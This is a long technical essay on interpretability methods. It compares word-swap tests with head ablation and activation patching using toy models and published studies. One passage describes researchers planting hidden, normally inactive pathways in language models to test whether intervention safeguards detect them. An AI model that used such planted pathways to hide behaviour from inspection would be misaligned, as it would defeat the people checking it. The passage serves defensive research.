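Zero ablation distinguishes the two heads in model X, which had the same flip rate even though only one of them worked. In the table, a negative margin favours the host's label and a positive one favours the donor's.

| Head | Original margin | After ablating the head | After swapping its top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, working head | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| X, idle head | −1 | −1 | +1 |
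| Y, any head | −3 | −2 | +3 |
| Z, any head | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Ablating the idle head changes nothing, which shows that the head has no effect, even though the swap test attributes one to it. But ablation gives identical results for models Y and Z. It shows that each head supplies a third of the margin, not that all three heads in Y depend on the same word. The swap does show this, because swapping in one new word reverses the whole margin in Y and only part of it in Z.

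If we count only flips, both tests miss every head in model Z. Zero ablation doesn't produce a clear flip in any of these models, because removing support for the host's label adds no support for the donor's. Even ablating all three heads in model Y or Z would only reduce the margin to 0, a tie. An ablation can flip a prediction only if the rest of the model already gives another label a higher score.

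Some real models resemble model Z. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies vision-language models on images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from prior knowledge. Of the examples flipped by ablating all 21 heads, 85.5% were not flipped by ablating any single one. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single ablations still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so counting only flips would have missed real contributions.

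### Earlier tests that counted changed decisions

Researchers counted changed decisions well before the swap was introduced. Serrano and Smith, whose comparison of top and random weights came up earlier, classified Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Most of their models first passed the text through an encoder, a recurrent or convolutional network that mixes information between words. Some models applied attention directly to the words, while others combined words into sentences and applied a second attention layer to those.

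*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) sets an item's attention weight to zero in the final attention layer and leaves everything before that layer unchanged. It then rescales the remaining weights so that the document's vector doesn't shrink to a size the model didn't see in training. This removes one item from a head's average, whereas head ablation replaces the whole average.

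Removing a single item rarely changed the decision. When Serrano and Smith kept removing items in order of weight, they often had to remove most of the document before a model with a recurrent encoder changed its decision. In several cases, they had to remove almost everything from at least half of the documents.

In models without an encoder, removing far fewer words changed the decision. On Amazon reviews, every ranking Serrano and Smith compared required removing more than half the words in at most 12.4% of cases. They suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions, so erasing one position leaves that evidence in others. A one-layer swap classifier is closer to the models without an encoder, because each position still contains only its own word when the head attends to it.

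Even so, this test would not show how concentrated attention is in the swap task, because removal alone can't flip the prediction while any of the host's words remain.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, came closer to the swap by deleting the word from the input, so the encoder also processed the changed text. Across five datasets and five encoders, deleting the top-attended word changed 8.4% of decisions with one attention function and 5.4% with another. When they ranked words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient, the rates rose to 11.7% and 8.2%. These rates reflect only the effect of deleting a word, so they aren't comparable with flip rates from swaps that also insert evidence for another label.

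### The dispute over attention as explanation

Serrano and Smith's experiments were part of a wider dispute that began in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently in models with recurrent encoders.

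The first test compared attention weights with gradients. On sentences labelled by sentiment, the average rank correlation was about 0.35 with a recurrent encoder and 0.60 with one that processed each word separately. On posts about hockey and baseball, the recurrent model's correlations were 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for the simpler model.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the encoded words fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

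Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their second test, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately without showing that any trained model would produce them. With 179 words in an average film review and a single number as output, it is easy to find different weights that give the same result. Such weights show that the original attention isn't the only possible explanation, but it could still be one.

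They also trained models with uniform attention from the start, to check whether the tasks needed attention. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. On hospital records of possible diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets from later tests because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

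A further test used the trained models' attention weights in a simpler classifier that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this classifier scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the trained models' weights. The trained models' weights must therefore have contained some information about which words matter, even for a different model.

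The swap task is a poor place to test attention as an explanation by Wiegreffe and Pinter's first standard, because Varre and colleagues deliberately made it solvable with uniform attention. But a trained classifier can still depend on its attention pattern in mixed sequences, and training a new model with uniform attention would not detect that dependence.

The dispute has since moved towards interventions, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also describes. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal if causal tests support it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that most of the early evidence came from encoder classifiers. It redistributes 16% to 24% of the attention in language models and tests whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

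People also still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses them to explain a model's predictions of which laws are relevant to a legal case. It checks the explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention and measuring how the predictions change, much as Serrano and Smith did.

### Why a head can matter when ablation changes nothing

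If ablating a head has no effect, the model may not use the head, or other components may make up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, where three "name-mover" heads normally help the model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three name-mover heads changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing heads one at a time underestimates the effects of both groups.

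*The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the answer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would have done. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, since ablation could also disrupt later layers.

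Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurs when single heads are ablated on ordinary text. They measured it by comparing the lost direct effect with the change in the correct token's score. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it overcompensated, so that ablating the head raised the score.

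Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, which magnifies shorter vectors more. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a score of 5, and removing it makes the final vector 5% shorter. LayerNorm then magnifies the remaining 4 to 4 / 0.95 = 4.21, so the score falls by 0.79 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

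Other repair comes from components that normally work against the ablated head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that suppress the name the model is about to predict. When the name-movers stop promoting that name, these heads suppress it less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons gradually from their normal value (a dose λ of +1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1) and measured how much later components contributed to the answer. The relation was close to a straight line:

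contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint, where λ = 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in a normal run and +0.5 at the midpoint. It responds to the core in the same way throughout, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. An experimenter who tested only those two points might mistake it for a backup that ablation had switched on.

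Of the 81 components the researchers tested downstream of the core, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the components' responses at intermediate doses left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence that much self-repair is already present before the ablation. However, it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

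*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives some reason to think that backup heads need a further explanation. When the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew while copy suppression almost disappeared. In a separate test, they removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads then contributed more to the answer, as expected if they offset the retrieval heads, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads therefore seem to react to a less direct effect of the ablation.

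Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name-movers present and once with them gone. Ablating a backup should have a larger effect when the name-movers are gone. They score this method by how often it ranks a known backup above another head, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

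These backups therefore depend on which heads are missing, not just on how badly removing them disrupts the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds the same in a vision model by comparing ablations with meaningless changes of equal size.

Self-repair is less of a problem in the one-layer swap classifiers because their heads run in parallel and can't respond to each other's loss, although LayerNorm or an MLP can still alter the effect of an ablation. In a two-layer classifier, a second-layer head could compensate for the loss of a first-layer one. These later components can also respond to a swap, so a small total effect doesn't prove that no head carried the new word's influence.

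### The replacement value changes the answer

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something, and zero isn't necessarily neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, because a head's normal output may be far from zero and later parts of the model may rely on that.

Suppose the working head in model X always adds 3 to the margin, plus −1 for a host word or +1 for a donor word, while the final layer subtracts 3. The model's predictions are the same as before, and the head now contributes 2 on a host sequence and 4 on a donor sequence. But the ablation results depend entirely on the replacement:

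| Replacement | Head's contribution | Margin | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Mean over both labels | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output from another host-label sequence | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Output from a donor-label sequence | 4 | +1 | −1 |

Zero ablation makes the model more confident in the host's label, so the head appears to oppose that label when it actually supports it. Mean ablation correctly removes the head's support. Resample ablation can have no effect or flip the prediction, depending on the unrelated input's label, so an experimenter needs to average over many inputs or choose them by label.

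The last column uses Ahmad and colleagues' scale. If *m* is the midpoint between the head's outputs on the two inputs, Δ is the second output minus the first, and *v* is the replacement, then

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

In the example, zero ablation gives λ = 2 × (3 − 0) / 2 = 3, three times the normal signal in its original direction. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average in their data, but it can still be a large dose when the component's values differ little between the two inputs.

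The choice of ablation also affects published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retests the proposed circuit for the name task, a set of heads that should reproduce the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The circuit scored lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can be especially disruptive to LayerNorm, and in one case it raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the ablated output with the constant that least reduces the model's performance.

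A null result is more convincing when several methods agree. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests whether particular heads in a model of gene activity help predict the effects of altering genes. Neither zeroing heads nor making the ten highest-ranked heads attend uniformly changed the model's accuracy score. A flaw in one replacement value is therefore unlikely to explain the null result, though other components could have compensated in both tests.

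To compare ablation with the swap, a sensible choice is to replace the head's output with its mean over equal numbers of host and donor sequences. In models X and Z, this moves a working head halfway from supporting the host's label to supporting the donor's, while the swap moves it all the way. Ablation should therefore shift the margin by about half as much as the swap, even when both tests work perfectly.

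## How does the swap compare with activation patching?

Activation patching, like ablation, changes one component and leaves the input unchanged. But it brings in information from a second input, so it can push the prediction towards the donor's label, as the swap can. Patching a head tests whether that head carries the difference between the two inputs. A swap can't show this when a model has several heads.

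### Patching one head

For a host and donor from the swap task, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the donor and store the head's output at the CLS position.
2. Run it on the host and record the class margin.
3. Run it on the host again, but replace the head's output at CLS with the stored one. Let all later parts respond as usual.
4. Compare the two host margins.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the shift by the whole difference between the two unpatched runs. In the terms used here,

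share of the change = (patched margin − host margin) / (donor margin − host margin)

A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means this head's output alone produced the donor's margin.

Patches need controls, just as swaps do. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces the outputs of selected heads in a language model. As controls, it patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but has different words, and it patches an equal number of random heads. For the classifier, a useful control donor is another sequence with the host's label, which should barely change the margin.

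In a classifier with one layer and one head, patching from the donor always produces the donor's label, whether the head attends to one word or equally to all ten, because the head is the only route from the words to the answer. The swap distinguishes these cases, because its expected flip rate is about 76% in the first and zero in the second.

The experimenter can also take the head's output from the swapped host, which is the host with the donor's top word in it. This measures the effect through a head, which is how much of the swap's effect that head carries. It reproduces the swap exactly when there is a single head, and splits the swap's effect between the heads when there are several.

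### Separating choosing from carrying

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its values, so patching the output doesn't show which of them matters. To find out, the experimenter can patch one and keep the other. In this example, the host is *otter heron newt vole* and the donor is *chisel rasp awl vice*, with the same scores and values as before. The margin is the *tool* score minus the *animal* score. Patching the weights copies each donor weight to the same position in the host.

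| Taken from the donor run | Margin on the host |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.97 |
| Attention weights only | −0.94 |
| Values only | +0.97 |
| Both (the head's whole output) | +0.94 |

Patching the attention weights measures the effect of which tokens the head attends to, and patching the values measures the effect of the information it moves from them. Here nearly all of the effect comes from the values, because every word in a sequence supports the same label, so which word the head attends to hardly matters.

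The choice matters much more in a mixed sequence. Putting *chisel* in place of *otter* gave a margin of −0.05, just short of a flip. If we give this mixed sequence the attention weights from the original animal sequence, *chisel* gets *otter*'s weight of 0.69, the margin rises to +0.41, and the prediction becomes *tool*. The value of *chisel* was therefore strong enough to flip the prediction, and the swap failed because *chisel* received too little attention.

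In a model with more than one layer, the experimenter can also patch a single route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that identified the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, calls this path patching. To measure a head's direct effect, the experimenter changes that head's output and freezes every other attention head at its original value, so the change can't reach the answer through another head. Feedforward networks and LayerNorm still recompute. To measure the route to a particular later head, the experimenter records the input that head would receive and inserts only that input in a final run.

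*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes how such patches separate a component's direct effect from its total effect. For example, patching a first-layer head might shift the margin by 2, while patching only its direct path to the answer shifts it by 0.5. If the effects are additive, the remaining 1.5 comes through second-layer heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the method into a way to state and test claims about which paths matter. In a one-layer classifier, no head reads another's output, so patching a head and patching its direct path give the same result.

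In a second layer, each position holds a mixture of words, so swapping the input word doesn't replace everything the head reads at the attended position. Patching the internal vector there does. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) do something similar with image classifiers in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*. They insert the internal vectors for one small region of an image into a run on a blank image, through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and read the result at the CLS token.

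They argue that inserting only the region's pixels would leave out the context that its vectors normally gain from the rest of the image. One region's vectors often carried too little information, so they also inserted those of its neighbours. On one standard test of whether a method finds the pixels that affect the prediction, the method beat nine others for three of the four classifiers tested. Every head can still read the inserted vectors, so, like the swap, the method measures the influence of a location rather than a head.

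### Models X, Y and Z

Patching distinguishes the working head from the idle head in model X. The donor in this table is an ordinary sequence with the other label. Model X has a margin of +1 on this donor, and models Y and Z have a margin of +3.

| Head | Original margin | After swapping its top word | After patching the head | Patch's share of the full change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, working head | −1 | +1 | +1 | 100% |
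| X, idle head | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0% |
| Y, any head | −3 | +3 | −1 | 33% |
| Z, any head | −3 | −1 | −1 | 33% |

Patching the idle head changes nothing, because its output never reaches the class scores.

In models Y and Z, patching one head produces a third of the full change, which is correct, since each model has three equal heads. Counting flips would miss this effect because the margin stays negative. Patching any two heads together would move the margin to +1 and flip the prediction.

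The two tests give different results for model Y. Swapping the shared word changes all three heads and shifts the margin by 6, while patching changes one head and shifts it by 2. Both results are correct, because the word controls the whole prediction and each head accounts for a third of the word's effect.

Patching from an ordinary donor doesn't distinguish model Y from model Z, because every head in both models shifts the margin by 2. Taking the outputs from the swapped host does distinguish them:

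| Model | Shift from the swap | Shift from patching each head separately |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Y | 6 | 2, 2 and 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2, 0 and 0 |

In each row, the separate shifts add up to the swap's effect. The swap measures how much the word matters, and patching then shows which heads carry its influence. After the swap, this breakdown takes only one more run per head.

The sums work because the heads' outputs add up in these models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a patching effect generally also includes interactions, where one component's effect depends on the state of the others. These interactions are negligible when the model is close to linear between the original and patched values, and grow with the distance between those values.

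In the earlier variant of model Z, for example, a later layer keeps the margin from falling below −1. Patching one head alone has no visible effect, but if another head has already been patched, the same patch raises the margin from −1 to +1. Patching heads one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

### Exchanging values inside a model

The closest earlier experiment to a swap inside a model is in *What's in Your Head?* (Geva, Katz and colleagues, 2021). Their model answers questions about the numbers in a passage, such as how many people live in three towns combined. An encoder turns the passage into vectors, and a decoder reads these through attention and writes the answer. The model also has an output layer, which the paper calls a head although it isn't an attention head, that extracts pieces of text. When the decoder answers, the model doesn't use this layer's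 output, but that output often contains the numbers needed for the calculation.

To test whether the decoder relies on those numbers, they swapped the value vectors of two digits in the passage and left the keys in place, so that when the decoder attended to one digit, it received the other's vector. They swapped the digit that the extraction layer rated most likely to start an extracted piece of text with a random digit. For the baseline, they swapped the two digits that the layer rated most likely to be irrelevant.

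The exchange changed the prediction on 40.6% of the 6,051 questions, while the baseline changed it on two (0.03%). This is good evidence that the decoder uses the vectors at the positions the extraction layer selects.

Geva and colleagues also checked whether the answer changed by the right amount. If the model calculates with the exchanged digit, swapping a 7 and a 9 should change the answer by 2 times a power of ten, such as 0.2, 2 or 20. This happened in 543 of the 2,460 changed answers (22.1%, against the 10% expected by chance), or 9% of all the questions. Most of the changes didn't follow this rule, but the rule is strict. Exchanging the digits of 27 gives 72, a change of 45, which doesn't count as predictable even if the model does the arithmetic correctly.

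Because the keys stayed in place, this experiment mainly tests carrying, although the exchanged values could change what later decoder layers attend to. Unlike the flip rate, it used two digits from the same passage, and its tokens were selected by the extraction layer rather than by attention weight. Like the swap, it affected every attention head that read those positions, so it can't show which heads carried the digits.

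### Scoring patches against a hypothesis

A flip is one kind of match between a hypothesis's prediction and a model's behaviour, and interchange intervention accuracy measures such matches more generally. The experimenter proposes a simple algorithm that the network might follow and pairs one of the algorithm's variables with a part of the network. They then copy that part's value from a source input into a run on a base input, make the same change in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) and *PLOT* (2026) both define the accuracy as the share of tests in which the outputs agree.

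Copying internal values between inputs can show that a network's internal steps don't match a proposed algorithm, even when its answers are correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that computes the logical operation AND correctly on all four possible inputs. When the experimenters copied internal values between inputs, the network matched the proposed algorithm only 81.25% of the time.

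The flip rate is close to an interchange intervention accuracy for the hypothesis that the classifier finds the top-attended word and gives that word's label. However, the swap replaces a word in the input and not an internal value. It also uses only pairs with different labels. With four equally common labels, a quarter of random pairs would share a label, and an accurate classifier would pass those tests automatically, so

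accuracy over all pairs = 0.25 + 0.75 × flip rate

Excluding pairs that share a label makes the flip rate easier to interpret. If they were included, a flip rate of zero would become an accuracy of 25%, and a flip rate of 76% would become 82%.

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) also excludes uninformative pairs and uses the term "flip rate" for patches inside a language model. One input might ask for the answer as "true" or "false" and the other as "cat" or "dog". The researchers copy the internal vector at the last token from the donor run to the host run and count how often the model gives the donor's answer in the host's label words. They use only pairs where this answer differs from the host's original one. A flip suggests that the copied vector holds the answer separately from the word that expresses it.

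Swap graphs use many patches to work out what a component encodes. Each node is an input, and two inputs are linked if exchanging the component's values between them barely changes the model's output. If the inputs in a cluster share a feature, the component may encode that feature. For a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, the inputs cluster by the name that the head copies.

The choice of output measure also matters for swap graphs. Patching one head never flips a prediction in model Y or Z, so a graph based on predictions would link every pair of inputs, and it would look as if the head encodes nothing. But a graph based on the class margin would separate the inputs by label.

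Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The experimenter replaces internal values throughout the model with values from random inputs, making only the replacements that should not matter if the explanation is right. If performance falls, the explanation is incomplete.

Researchers used this method to study a small transformer that judges whether strings of parentheses are balanced. They first proposed that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from other strings that gave the same result on this check. The model kept most of its performance. It kept more when the check also required the string to begin with an opening parenthesis, so the original explanation was close but incomplete. Similarly, a high flip rate can be consistent with a rule that only approximates the one the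 classifier follows.

### Choosing inputs and measures

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the details of patching affect its results. One of their examples is the name task in GPT-2 small. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct completion from "Mary" to "John". This resembles the swap, except that both versions are ordinary sentences with a correct answer.

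Another common method adds large random noise to the chosen word's vector instead of replacing the word. In normal sentences, the name-mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the name preserved this pattern but reversed the names' roles. Adding noise broke the pattern, and the heads gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

The noise also made patching less effective. Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of the heads that guide the name-movers' attention. This recovered the whole difference between the two names' scores after a name replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. They therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones whenever possible, so that the model processes familiar kinds of input.

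For the swap task, this is a reason to patch from an ordinary donor sequence rather than a swapped host, which mixes words from two labels. But only patching from the swapped host shows which heads carry the influence of one particular word. An experimenter could reasonably try both kinds of patching and look more closely at heads where the results disagree.

The choice of which word to replace also affects which heads a test finds. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", patching found only one of the three name-movers. When they replaced both names in the first clause with random ones, almost every version of the test found all three. They suggest that different replacements trace different information through the model, so they recommend trying several.

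Their preferred measure is the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers, which corresponds to the class margin. A head that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change this difference. The measure can also detect heads that work against the correct answer, which probabilities can miss. In one test, the altered sentence left the original name with an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head known to suppress that name lowered it by 0.022, just short of the threshold for detection. The score difference has no such floor, and it did detect the head.

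Counting flips is cruder still, so the class margin is the better measure for patches as well as swaps.

### Internal states that no input produces

Patching avoids out-of-distribution inputs, but it can create unusual states inside the model. All three heads in model Y read the same word, so they all support the same label on any real input. After a patch, one head supports the donor's label and the other two support the host's, which no input to model Y can produce. In model Z, the same patch creates a state that a swapped sequence also produces. Patching can therefore take a model further from its normal behaviour than the swap does.

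Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's normal internal states fill a disc of radius 1. One state lies 1 to the right of the centre and another lies 1 above it. Copying the first state's horizontal coordinate into the second gives a state 1 to the right and 1 above, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also measured three common kinds of intervention in real models, and all three produced states that differed from the normal ones.

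An unusual state is harmless if what makes it unusual doesn't affect the later parts of the model. In model Y, the later parts only add the heads' outputs, so the patch still measures each head's contribution correctly. The result can be misleading if the intervention activates a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on normal inputs, and that pathway affects the answer.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two classes, A and B, to show how this can happen. They add the average difference between the classes to the internal state of a B input to turn it into A. The prediction becomes A, but for one of the two B inputs, the only active unit in the next layer is one that never responds to normal A inputs, so the patch produces the expected answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

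One safeguard is to measure how far a patched state lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this automatically. It flags distant states and labels them harmful if the patch produces at least 10% of the effect being explained. But a patch that works through the normal pathway can also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish it from one that works through a hidden pathway.

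Liu and Chen (2026) tested such safeguards in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect normal behaviour. After an intervention, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see whether the expected answer had depended on them.

Distance from normal states was a poor warning sign that a success came through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. When models chose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46. The measure that *reward-lens* uses scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across models, tasks and types of pathway. A small, normal-looking change sometimes triggered a planted pathway, while genuine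 successes often needed larger changes.

After the intervention, a better method forced later neurons to stay within their normal range for the answer the model gives, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

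The risk also depends on how the experimenter chooses the patch. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the internal direction that best produces the expected answer. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The search found these pathways because they were an easy way to get the right answer. Patching a head chosen in advance has the advantage of involving no such search.

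In the original models, without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found no successful full patches that relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but their check covered only feedforward neurons at the final position, and it detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual. The result also doesn't rule out problems with single-head patches, because a full patch replaces the whole vector at one position, whereas a single-head patch mixes that head's donor output with the other heads' host outputs.

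Several kinds of evidence are more convincing than one patch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new prompts and patches of unrelated states. For a small classifier, the swap should be added to these methods because it has a different weakness from patching. The swap gives the model an unusual input, while patching creates an unusual internal state. If both tests point to the same word and head, neither weakness is likely to explain the result.

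### The three tests side by side

The table compares a swap of one head's top-attended word with ablating and patching that head.

| | Token swap | Head ablation | Head patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One word in the host | The head's output, which becomes zero, an average or an unrelated value | The head's output, which becomes its value on the donor |
| What stays fixed | The other words and the model's weights | The input and all components that don't depend on the head | The input and all components that don't depend on the head |
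| Positive result | The new word can move the answer towards the donor's label, by any route | The answer depends on what the head normally adds | The head can carry information that moves the answer towards the donor's label |
| Null result | The remaining words outweigh the new one, or the model gives it too little weight | The model doesn't use the head here, other parts compensate, or the replacement resembles the normal output | The head carries no relevant difference between the inputs, or later parts cancel its effect |
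| Null result if one counts only flips | The margin may still have shifted, as in model Z | The margin may still have shifted, as in models Y and Z | The margin may still have shifted, as in models Y and Z |
| Typical false reading | "This head carries the word", although the head may be idle, as in model X | "This head opposes the label", although zero may be far from its normal output | "The model normally works this way", although the patch may have activated a hidden pathway |

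## What would the test need on a language model?

No published study appears to have computed this flip rate on a pretrained language model. The flip rates in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, described earlier, come from patching internal vectors, not from swapping words in the input.

The original procedure relies on features of the swap task that ordinary text lacks. In that task every word indicates the label, word order has no effect, each word is a single token, and there are only four possible answers. Most language models also have no CLS token and predict the next token from the vector at the last position, so an experimenter would rank tokens by the attention weight they receive from that position.

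### When the top-attended token is a sink

In a language model, the token with the largest weight is often an attention sink. One reason, suggested by Varre and colleagues' theory, is that training with softmax moves every position's attention onto the same token if a head has to add the same vector at every position. Spreading the weight over several tokens could produce that vector equally well, so the task doesn't require a sink.

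They checked this in the two-layer models that complete a repeated pair of tokens. Most tokens in each input are random, so the model has nothing to predict at those positions. They called a head a sink head if it put more than 90% of its weight at those positions on the first token. Attention functions with positive weights and a divisor consistently produced more sink heads than functions that lack a divisor or allow negative weights.

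Their comparison of two 7-billion-parameter language models, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. The models had matching hyperparameters and training compute, but the softmax heads gave their top token a much larger share of the weight, on average, than the sigmoid heads did. For scale, if a head attended evenly to all the tokens available at each position, its top token's share would average about 2.4% on a text of 256 tokens, the longest that Varre and colleagues used.

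This average doesn't show which token received the weight, so it can be the same for a head that concentrates on a sink and one that concentrates on an informative word. The difference matters for the swap because many language models start every input with the same special token. If that token receives the most weight in both inputs, swapping it changes nothing, and the flip rate is zero however much the head contributes to the answer.

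An experimenter would therefore have to leave sinks out of the ranking, just as the original procedure leaves out CLS. One way to find them is to run the model on unrelated texts and note which positions get most of a head's weight every time. The top remaining token may have very little weight, so the results should also include the swapped token's weight.

Other special tokens need the same precaution. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that answers a question about a text by choosing among options. The model scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. In the first layer of a version the researchers had fine-tuned, 87.7% of the attention from these markers went to markers.

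### Exchanging words inside a sentence

In ordinary text, the new word must fit the sentence as well as take the old word's position. *The movie was great* and *The movie was terrible*, an example from *MindCraft* (2025), differ in one word and are both normal sentences. The top-attended words from two unrelated reviews often won't fit each other's sentences. If a head attends most to "superb" in one review and to "yawned" in the other, the swap could produce *The acting was yawned*, and the broken grammar might then cause a flip.

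Fluent replacements keep news articles closer to normal text, as they did with the film reviews. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had editor models rewrite the chosen words, 4.5% to 6.4% of the altered articles were out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model. When they replaced those words with a mask or unknown-word placeholder, 86.4% to 99.9% were.

Many words and most full names also span several tokens. If the top-attended token is the second half of a surname, exchanging only that token could create a name that appears in neither input. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) gives some evidence that this would happen. It scored each token by its attention weight and by how strongly the head's values at that position favoured one label. Within a word, the highest score tended to fall on a later token than with two other methods. In the film rating "4/10",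 for example, the "10" scored higher than the "4", because the rating is only clear once both numbers have appeared. It is safer to add up the attention weights of all the tokens in a word or name and exchange them together.

The old and new words should also have the same number of tokens. An extra token shifts every later word by one position. If the experimenter also copies internal values between runs, each later position then receives a value computed for the neighbouring word, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out. Matching the lengths restricts the choice of words. In Khan and colleagues' data, only 86% of the option names had the same token length as the name that replaced them.

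### Information that has moved to another position

By the later layers, much of what a word contributes may be stored somewhere else. Khan and colleagues traced this in Laya by moving each option's name onto another option's description, which often made the model choose the wrong option. They then copied internal vectors from the run with the original names into the run with the moved names, and measured how much of the correct option's lost margin came back. These are the results for 160 questions, with the model's 28 layers numbered from zero:

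| Vectors copied | After layer 12 | After layer 16 | After layer 20 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the name tokens | 93% | 56% | 17% | 0% |
| Those at the markers | 4% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

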